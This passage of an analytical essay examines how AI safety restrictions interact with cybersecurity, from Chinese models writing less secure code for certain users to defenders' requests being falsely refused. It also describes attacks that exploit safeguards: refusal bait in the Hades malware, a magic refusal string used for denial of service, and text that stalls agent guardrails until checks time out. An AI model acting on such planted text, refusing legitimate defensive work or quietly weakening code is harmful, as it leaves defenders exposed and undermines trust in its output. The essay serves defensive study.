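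The closest thing to a test of newer models comes from Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works largely for the American government. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, the firm ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the American Claude Opus 4.6. It tested what happens when the user seems to work for the American government, rather than when the prompt names groups that China's government dislikes. The four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code in that case, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor.

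Booz Allen's result only loosely replicates CrowdStrike's. Tom's Hardware reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients in CrowdStrike's tests. Both results could be true, since the models differ and a government agency is not a typical American client. But no known restriction requires these models to withhold help from American officials, so political censorship explains Booz Allen's result less easily than CrowdStrike's.

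Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* reports that the same trigger could make the same model refuse in one run and write weak code in the next. Most companies run each prompt only once before they buy a model, so they could easily miss the problem or mistake a fluke for a pattern.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), which used no political triggers, shows how large such flukes can be. It tested whether a user's stated background affects the code that two Western models write. In code from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, an automatic scanner found 48 security issues when no background was stated and between 34 and 71 when one was. The researchers saw no systematic pattern, but reporting only the background with 71 issues would have shown a 48% increase, almost the same as the one CrowdStrike announced for Tibet.

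### The missing twin

A larger study that confirmed CrowdStrike's result would show that R1 writes less secure code in certain contexts, but not that censorship is the reason. To show that, researchers would need a version of R1 trained the same way but without the political restrictions, and DeepSeek has not released one.

CrowdStrike says it "lacks sufficient information" to determine the cause and offers only a possible explanation. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. Instead, training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so to behave badly when they appear, as a form of emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 can learn to misbehave in some contexts and not others, but they trained it on insecure code, not on politics.

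A simpler explanation is that R1 may have been trained on much less good software from Tibet than from the United States, in which case an uncensored R1 would do just as badly. R1 may also write worse code whenever the prompt contains distracting detail. Restriction could still be the cause, but in a simpler way than CrowdStrike suggests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that R1 can stop reasoning step by step when asked a sensitive question, and CrowdStrike found that models that reason generally write more secure code. If a mention of Tibet shortened R1's reasoning, this alone could produce more flaws. CrowdStrike has the reasoning for every response and could check its length.

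Politicians and policy groups have been less cautious. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, said the study highlighted threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, as saying the study showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. Both readings suggest intent, but the study gives no evidence of it and CrowdStrike considered it unlikely.

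Researchers could get closer to a proper comparison using existing models. Some have edited R1's weights to remove the censorship, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that the edited versions answer political questions while largely keeping their scores on standard tests. Running CrowdStrike's 121 configurations on R1 and on an edited version would show whether the gap in code security disappears along with the refusals. If it did, censorship would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because the editing might have removed the refusals but left other effects of the political training.

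Another candidate is the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics. The public R1's answers differed clearly from those of the comparison models, which were mostly Western, but the Amazon-hosted version's answers did not. On sensitive American topics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. But the audit doesn't establish what Amazon's version changes, so a difference in code security between the two could have causes other than their handling of China-sensitive topics.

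Researchers could also compare models derived from DeepSeek's that are censored to varying degrees, to see whether the more censored ones write worse code for Tibet. CrowdStrike tested a smaller Llama model trained to imitate R1's answers and found that it often had even stronger biases than R1. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model derived from DeepSeek's that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which the original denied.

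### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

The cause is easier to identify when a model openly refuses. If it refuses a defender's request that it has the skill to fulfil, refusal training is almost certainly responsible, and an unrestricted version would probably have answered. Researchers still need to show that the request was legitimate and that the refusal did some harm.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students protect live systems while professionals attack them. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

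The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a computer so that it is harder to attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about reading logs.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or similar signs that the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

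The study is valuable because the requests came from people doing real defensive work under pressure, but several of its figures are less reliable than they look. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack words as "semantically equivalent", but they didn't match them in pairs. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something closer to an attack than one who doesn't, so the ratio of 2.72 mixes the effect of the word with the effect of the task. The models apparently reacted more to what the students asked for than to particular words. A program that predicted refusals from a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning would rate a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one 83% of the time. A program that looked only for attack words and claims of permission would do so 57% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the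 time.

Some refusals may also have been reasonable. One student asked for a tool that would keep trying default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a team. Everyone in the competition had permission to do this, but the model could not confirm that, and the tool would work just as well for an attacker.

Judging by the percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word, and only about ten of those also claimed authorisation. The paper's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both, therefore seems to come from about five refusals.

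Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for typical phrases. Three of them read 200 answers and found refusals in 35%, while the program had found them in 50%. Their labels matched the program's on 80% of the answers, so about 35 of the 100 refusals found by the program were not refusals. The rate for malware analysis may be inflated more than the others, because the program treated "potentially malicious" as a sign of refusal, and a helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain that phrase.

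The researchers also tested whether claims of authorisation cause refusals. They rewrote requests to remove these claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. By their description, a model had already refused the requests they rewrote. Because a model's answers vary, some of these requests might have succeeded on a second try with the same wording. Resending the originals would have shown how many.

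The largest gap is in the evidence that refusals cause harm. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. A student whose question was refused could rephrase it, try another model or look up the answer. An automated agent might have none of these options, and Campbell and colleagues worry that one could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done. They didn't test agents, and the models they tested are now at least two generations behind, so current refusal rates could be higher or lower.

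### False refusals during a real attack

The best-documented case of refusals hindering real defenders is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where leading commercial models refused to help investigate. Hugging Face wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

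The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. The stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log never left its systems. The company doesn't name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

Under the comparison test, this delay is a harm added by the restriction, since unrestricted versions of the same models would have started on the log at once. The harm was probably small. Hugging Face doesn't report how long it took to switch models or suggest that the attacker gained anything from the delay, and it says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures". But few victims of an attack could run a large AI model at short notice as easily. A hospital without the hardware or the staff might have had to read the log by hand.

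SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep a model they can run themselves. That's sensible, but it leaves defenders to work around false refusals by maintaining a second model, which they would also need to test for restrictions. If CrowdStrike is right about R1, a human rights group investigating an attack on Uyghur activists might want to know how a Chinese backup model such as GLM-5.2 handles that subject.

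The attacker at Hugging Face set off the safeguards with ordinary attack commands, and nothing suggests that this was deliberate. The same effect should therefore be easy to produce on purpose.

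## Attacks that make a model refuse

The false refusals that slowed Hugging Face's investigators were accidental. A month earlier, malware authors had tried to cause refusals deliberately by adding text about nuclear and biological weapons to code that an AI model might check. How much this helps an attacker depends on what the surrounding system does when the model doesn't answer.

### The Hades packages

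Programmers rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker who gets malicious code into a package can reach everyone who installs it. Many development teams now use language models to check suspicious packages, because a model can often identify what a program does even when its author has scrambled the code.

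Hades is one wave of Shai-Hulud, a series of package attacks that steals passwords and other credentials from programmers' computers. The Hacker News' *Hades PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that the security company Socket first found 37 malicious files across 19 Python packages. The files tried to run as soon as Python started, then downloaded the software they needed to run a scrambled JavaScript program. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a further wave of packages. Some were genuine biological research tools that the attackers had infected, and others were fakes with names similar to those of popular packages.

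The JavaScript program began with a long comment that, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, told the model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons. Computers skip comments when they run code, so Socket's researchers, quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), concluded that the malware's author meant this one for AI tools. If a scanner passes the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, the model may refuse or become confused before it reaches the malware.

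JFrog, another security company, found a similar file in an npm package. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) contrasts it with ordinary prompt injection, which would try to make the scanner report that the file is safe. The text in this file only had to stop the scanner from answering, and the attacker tried to do this by imitating classified documents about weapons.

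### How well the bait worked

Some packages that steal passwords also contain a request about weapons. The request is probably bait to make a model refuse to examine the package, since it has no other obvious use in such a program. Neither Socket nor JFrog has said how often the bait worked against scanners in real use, or which scanners it worked on. Nobody knows how many people installed a baited package because a model had refused to examine it.

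In a small test by JFrog, Cohen gave the same file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces and a coding agent, and to a version of Qwen running on a local machine. Claude refused in every setup. Gemini refused through its programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen read the whole file and pointed out the bait and the scrambled code. Cohen doesn't report how many times he tried each setup, and he warns that the results will change as companies adjust their safeguards.

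He also saw some of the blocked answers begin to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before a safeguard replaced them with a refusal. This is the best evidence that the bait exploits a weakness added by the safeguard, because those models had the necessary skill and would presumably have finished the analysis without it. The two Gemini results also support this conclusion, although the chatbot and the programming interface may differ in more than their safeguards.

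Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that a user on X asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file, and Fable paused the chat. The article calls this test "by no means scientific" and says companies will probably configure dedicated malware scanners more carefully.

The bait does nothing against conventional detection. Socket's researchers say that it is "not a magical bypass against static detection", which examines code without running it. Static detection looks for known patterns or for data so random that it probably hides something, and a comment about weapons doesn't change either. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) says the company quarantined six Hades packages within 30 minutes of their publication, and describes the unusual tool the attackers used to upload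 them as an immediate red flag. Cohen also lists signs in JFrog's file that anyone could find without AI. For example, a script ran on installation in a package that should have contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run.

Running a package in a sandbox should also expose the malware, but Tom's Hardware reports that it could wipe itself when it detected a sandbox. A team that used a model alongside these other methods would therefore have lost little protection against baited packages, while one that relied only on a model could have lost all of it.

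### Anthropic's test string

The Hades authors had to guess what would make a model refuse. For Claude, anyone could once look up the answer in Anthropic's documentation.

Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's safety classifiers have been able to stop an answer partway through. The developer's program then receives the unfinished text and a code marking the refusal. Developers need to check that their programs handle this properly, but testing with a prompt that breaks the rules is awkward, and the prompt may not cause a refusal. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* therefore gave them a string that triggered a refusal on demand.

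The string also worked when it reached Claude in third-party text, because the model receives instructions and data in one stream. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists customer forms, support tickets, wiki pages and error logs as places where an attacker could have planted it.

A single copy of the string could keep causing refusals. Programs built on a language model usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, because the model doesn't otherwise remember it. Once the string was in the conversation, every later message failed until someone removed the string or started a new conversation. In a chat shared by several people, one participant could shut off the assistant for everyone.

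An attacker could also use the string to avoid scrutiny. Frichette suggests that a customer might put it in their own messages to stop an automated compliance check. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik describes a system that uses Claude to decide which checks to run on a document or program. If the document contains the string, Claude stops before choosing any checks, and the record can look as if the assessment finished normally. Olejnik notes that dangerous-sounding words can also cause refusals, but less predictably, because the result depends on the context and the provider's policies.

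Some people used the string without wanting to do harm. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr explains that he added it to every page of his blog because he was receiving so much AI-generated spam. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, he got a message that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had paused the chat. A reader asked whether the string would also keep Claude away from code repositories, and Aphyr thought it probably would and was inclined to try it.

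Frichette calls the string for testing Claude's refusals an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude, since developers could have filtered it out of untrusted text. That puts too much of the responsibility on developers. Anthropic could have provided the same test through a separate setting that outside text couldn't reach, so that no one needed a filter. The string is a clear case of a weakness added by restricting a model, because developers would have no refusals to test if the model never refused.

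Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. The 13 May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation page *Streaming refusals* no longer includes the string and doesn't mention its removal. Anthropic could retire the string because it had no purpose beyond testing. Text about weapons is a harder problem because it triggers safeguards that the company wants to keep.

### Blocking ordinary requests

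Researchers had studied deliberate false refusals well before Hades. In the 2024 study in which they blocked over 97% of ordinary requests to Llama Guard 3, Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers with less access. An attacker with only black-box access to the classifier still blocked about 85% of requests by adding roughly 12 characters at the end. The same approach blocked at most 15.5% of requests to GPT-4o. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests when reused on Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o.

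Zhang and colleagues credit reasoning for GPT-4o's resistance, which seems doubtful because GPT-4o isn't normally considered a reasoning model. Newer safeguards weren't always more resistant. When the researchers inserted text at a random position in each request, the first version of Llama Guard blocked 53.5% of requests and the third blocked 83.5%. Developers may have made the classifier better at recognising harmful requests without checking how easily someone could trigger it with harmless ones.

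An attacker with access to a model's fine-tuning data could make the model itself refuse ordinary requests. Ten poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of them, and 20 examples with a trigger in the prompt raised the rate to 77.8%. The same attacks made GPT-4o refuse 2.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

The two defences tested against the attack on classifiers did more harm than good. Both made the attack less effective, but the classifiers then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

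These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Zhang and colleagues also assumed a more cautious attacker than the one behind Hades. They looked for short, innocent-looking text that a person reading the prompt would overlook. The Hades attacker wrote openly about weapons, which any human reviewer would notice at once, and so presumably expected nobody to review the text.

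### Stalling a guardrail

A safeguard can also fail by taking too long. Some agents have a guardrail, a second model that decides whether to allow each action the agent proposes. The guardrail reads the user's task, the proposed action and any outside material the agent has seen, then writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The agent can't act until it receives that verdict.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tried to make a guardrail reason for as long as possible. They found that puzzles and other distractions barely worked, because a guardrail mostly treats them as material to inspect. Six earlier such methods lengthened the reasoning of a Claude 3.5 Haiku guardrail by at most 20%. Text that resembled part of a safety assessment worked much better, because the guardrail treated it as an extension of its task and went through every item.

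The researchers developed the text on one small open-weight guardrail and tested it on eight models, including that one. The text made the models' reasoning 13 to 63 times as long. The researchers describe this as an increase in tokens, but they calculated these figures by counting characters. Some of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning also became about 18 to 24 times as long. Producing a new version of the text for code repositories cost between $0.07 and $0.46.

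Text planted in messages between agents caused an average delay of eight times the normal one, compared with 1.6 times for text in the user's own instructions. In the worst case, a guardrail check on a message between agents took 730.8 seconds, or 148 times as long as normal. One slow check could also hold up agents that had never seen the planted text. When several agents shared a guardrail, the other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds and the system's total output fell by 23.3%.

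Zhou and colleagues also argue that more capable guardrails are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully. Their evidence is mixed. In a test with web pages, the planted text slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 6.9. A model that reasons at length normally takes longer to respond, so the same added delay is a smaller multiple of its normal time.

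A common filter for prompt injection didn't recognise the planted text, which reads like ordinary writing about safety. Operators can limit how long the guardrail may run, but must then decide what happens when it reaches the limit.

### When the guardrail runs out of time

A system fails open if it allows an action when a check doesn't finish, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Zhou and colleagues compared the two policies on a shopping site they built, using ten tasks and a limit of 30 seconds per check. Without the attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, it completed six when the system failed open and three when it failed closed. Failing closed blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

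The difference between five and six means little with only ten tasks, but one purchase is more informative. With the policy that failed open, ten of the guardrail's checks timed out over 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and placed an order without review. The user had asked for that purchase, so no harm was done, but a fraudulent order would also have gone unreviewed.

A delay becomes a safety failure when an action goes ahead because its check ran out of time. If ordinary traffic overloads a guardrail, most of the unchecked actions are harmless, as most actions are. But an attacker can choose which check runs out of time, and will choose one that would have blocked something. Zhou and colleagues report that this happened in their experiment with several agents, where an exhausted guardrail passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. They don't say how often.

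The comparison test also gives different results for the two policies. If the system fails open, the agent does at most what it would have done without a guardrail, so the restriction has failed but hasn't directly added a weakness. Misplaced trust in the restriction can still cause harm, for instance if a company gave the agent access to payments only because it expected the guardrail to review them. If the system fails closed, the lost work is an added weakness, because an agent without a guardrail would have kept working.

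An operator can use different policies for different actions. An agent could keep searching for products after an unfinished guardrail check but wait for a person before it pays. Giving each agent its own allowance of guardrail time would also stop one poisoned document from holding up the other agents.

### Treating a refusal as an unfinished check

A company that uses a model to scan packages for malware must also decide what to do when the model refuses. Suppose it scans 1,000 malicious packages, and 100 of them contain bait that makes the model refuse. The model catches 95% of the other 900, which is 855. If the company treats a refusal as a clean result, it stops only those 855 packages and lets 145 through. If it holds the refused packages for review, and we count them as stopped, it stops 955 and lets 45 through.

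| Scanner | Baited packages stopped | Other packages stopped | Total stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and the system treats refusals as clean | 0 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 855 | 145 |
| Refuses, and the system holds refused packages | 100 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 955 | 45 |
| Never refuses | 95 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 950 | 50 |

The last row assumes that a model without refusals would catch 95% of baited packages too. Treating refused packages as clean then lets through 95 that the unrestricted model would have caught. Holding refused packages for review stops five more than the unrestricted model does, because the bait triggers a refusal even on packages that the model might otherwise have missed.

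Treating refusals as clean would also give attackers a strong reason to use bait. If all 1,000 malicious packages contained working bait, a system with that policy would stop none of them. A system that held any package the model refused would stop them all, so attackers would have no reason to use bait against it.

A developer can easily build the first kind of system by accident. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors won't detect it. Batch results also list a refused request as "succeeded". A program that searches each answer for the word "malicious" would find nothing in the refusal and continue to the next answer.

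Scanners therefore need a third result besides clean and malicious. Olejnik suggests "assessment incomplete", followed by another attempt by a different route. Cohen advises sending refused files to conventional analysis, a sandbox or a person. Anthropic recommends retrying on another of its models, because the same model will usually refuse again. That may be enough for an ordinary false refusal. But Claude refused JFrog's file in every setup Cohen tried, so a model from another company would be a better choice for the retry, if it is about as good at finding malware.

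Filtering out the bait before the model reads the file is less dependable. A filter would have caught Anthropic's test string, which never varied, but bait about weapons can be worded in many ways. A scanner could remove all comments, since they don't affect the program, but attackers could put bait elsewhere in the file.

### The cost in false alarms

Holding every refused package for review also delays harmless ones. Suppose the same company scans 100,000 harmless packages and the model refuses 1% of them. With the 100 baited packages, the company would have 1,100 to review, and only one in 11 would be malicious. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 183 hours.

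Conventional tools can do much of this work. If they cleared 90% of the harmless packages and none of the malicious ones, people would have 200 left to review, half of them malicious. The review would take about 33 hours. In practice, the tools would also clear some malicious packages, so the company would have to choose between fewer reviews and fewer missed attacks.

Some harmless packages will be especially likely to cause refusals, because software for biological research may mention dangerous organisms and security tools contain attack code. Hades infected biological research packages, where a reviewer might easily mistake a refusal about biology for an ordinary false alarm.

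Cohen recommends treating text written to manipulate an analyser as a warning sign in itself. This is a sensible way to decide which packages to review first, but such text isn't proof of malware. Aphyr's string was a protest against spam, and a scanner couldn't distinguish an attacker from a programmer who put the string in a repository to keep Claude out. Blocking such packages automatically would penalise developers who haven't harmed their users.

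An attacker could also flood the review queue by publishing thousands of harmless packages that contain bait. The reviewers would then stall as the guardrail did, and the company would have to decide whether to hold unreviewed packages or let them through. Holding them is safer for most packages, since programmers can usually keep using the previous version for a few days. It is riskier when the new version fixes a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so reviewers should check those packages first.

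## Models released with reduced cyber capabilities

The bait in Hades targeted safeguards that developers had added to stop people from misusing AI models. In 2026, developers tightened these safeguards, and some also tried to make the models themselves worse at hacking. Anthropic tried this while training Claude Opus 4.7, and Moonshot tried it by filtering the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic left the model's hacking ability in place and relied mainly on strict safety classifiers. Customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks after researchers found a way past the classifiers.

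### Training a skill down

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it had recently given several large technology companies access to a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to test for defensive work. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and limited its release to prevent misuse. Bathgate writes in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that the company described Opus 4.7's cyber skills as "not as advanced" as those of Mythos. Bathgate couldn't remember another developer deliberately trying to weaken one of its leading models.

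Anthropic invited security professionals to apply to a verification programme. Such a programme could exempt a penetration tester from the safeguards that block high-risk requests, but it presumably couldn't restore a skill that training had reduced unless Anthropic gave verified customers a different set of weights. Reducing skills in training can therefore leave trusted defenders with a less capable model even when they are exempt from the safeguards.

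The evidence on how much cyber capability Opus 4.7 lost is indirect. In tests by Heldt and colleagues, it was better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them, although a reduction aimed at attack should weaken exploitation more than repair. The gap might have been even larger without the reduction, or the reduction might have weakened both skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists Opus 4.7 among the models that could write code demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability, but this was an easy case, since the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5 could do it too.

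Nobody has shown that attackers undid the reduction in Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, or that the reduction made the model worse at defence. Showing either would require comparing the model with a version trained without the reduction.

Not teaching a model to hack may also have a limited effect. Anthropic reportedly did not train a later model, Claude Opus 5, on cyber tasks, yet it came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. If so, the ability to find flaws comes largely from general programming skill, while exploiting them depends more on practice. Many defenders would welcome such a model because they need to find flaws in their own software and can often fix them without a finished exploit, though penetration testers would lose more.

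### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. This limits what removing data could achieve because, unlike the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch, K3.1 Pro started from a model that presumably already had a good deal of security knowledge.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's account of how it reduced the model's cyber capabilities. The company noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its later training grew. It traced this to security material in the text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept general coding tasks.

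Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems a little generous, because the removed tasks included vulnerability research, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Although Moonshot may not have wanted a hacking model, it had rewarded the model for some of the work involved in hacking.

To measure the effect, Moonshot tested both versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeded if it achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning it could make the target run any code an attacker chose. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

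The share of unsolved tasks therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can try more than three times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the unfiltered version would succeed on about 54% of attempts and the released one on about 43%. Given five attempts, the released version would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less with the hardest ones, but an attacker could probably still recover some of the lost performance by paying for more attempts.

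The gap could also be partly chance, depending on the number of tasks. If the test had only 21 tasks, the percentages would mean that one version solved 19 and the other 17, a difference that chance could easily explain. If it had 200 tasks, the versions would have solved 181 and 162, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for a difference that large.

Nobody had to bypass or undo anything to get the 81%, so it isn't evidence of a failed restriction in the strict sense. Moonshot reduced the model's cyber skill somewhat and then released it. Its stated aim was modest. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying that it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company also claimed K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer can meet that standard and still release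 a more dangerous model each year, as long as the closed models improve too.

### What outside testers found in Kimi K3

The most detailed independent evidence on Moonshot's models concerns Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The British and American institutes tested it together and published joint findings. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores its progress towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%.

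The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts understate the gap. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it.

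Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3.1 Pro achieved it on 81% of Moonshot's tasks. One explanation is that further training improved the model enormously even without the security data, in which case removing the data did little to prevent a large gain in attack skill. The other is that Moonshot's tasks are much easier, which would make the 81% less alarming, though the test may then not show much about how the restriction affects harder attacks.

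Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would help settle this. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, but no outside test of the model's cyber skills seems to have appeared by early December. The licence permits fine-tuning, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so researchers could also try to train the missing skill back in. Many of them will be unable to run the model because its 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the necessary hardware.

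The published scores also don't show whether K3.1 Pro became worse at defence. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so removing the security data didn't ruin its general programming. But the test doesn't measure whether the programs are secure. Moonshot has both the filtered and unfiltered versions, so it could look for an added weakness by having them repair the same flaws and write the same ordinary programs. This would be much cheaper than training new models from scratch.

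### Tencent, Alibaba and China's export rules

Other Chinese developers took similar steps in November 2026. In an article carried by Business Standard, Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Alibaba withheld the weights of the latest version of Qwen, its flagship model, so users can't download or modify the full version. In August, Z.ai had instead carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

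Withholding a model's weights prevents outsiders from tampering with any restrictions the developer adds, but doesn't itself make the model less capable. It also prevents defenders from running the model privately, the way Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 in July. A company that depends on a hosted Qwen model would have to send its attack logs to Alibaba, where safeguards might block them.

Z.ai's approach avoids both drawbacks, but it protects only organisations that hear about their flaws and fix them in time. Once the weights are public, attackers can look for flaws that the reviews missed.

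Ding and Anderson write that the recent Chinese models have better defensive skills as well as weaker offensive ones, but they give no test results. If this is true, it is the result a developer would want from a restriction. Without scores from unrestricted versions, we can't tell whether defence improved because of the restriction, despite it or for unrelated reasons.

Trade policy may influence these decisions as much as concern about misuse does. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft could also limit the use abroad of models that the government considers "world-leading". Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. To satisfy an export rule, a developer needs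 its model to look less capable on whatever test the government uses, but that may not make the model less useful to criminals.

Researchers at CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models and estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025.

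Restricting a closed model might also weaken other companies' models that are trained on its answers. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers, and The Decoder suggests that this could explain K3's poor cyber results. Fable's classifiers would have kept most offensive work out of those answers. The accusation is unproven, and K3 could be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

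### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with the company's strongest safeguards to date, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. When Fable 5's classifiers block a cyber request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete these high-risk requests.

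Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and nearly all dangerous requests score above 60. Blocking everything above 30 instead of 60 would stop more of the dangerous requests, but also many harmless ones that score between 30 and 60. Anthropic calls this extra range a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

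The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who rewords a request may lower its score slightly and get an answer that the classifier would otherwise have blocked. With a wide margin, that answer is more likely to be harmless, so a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily give the attacker anything dangerous.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's early figures showed that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable's own answers. This is an average over all users, so it is weak evidence about how security teams were affected. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the 95% figure could still be true.

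In a later post, Anthropic explains which kinds of work Fable 5 should refuse:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from security software | Block |
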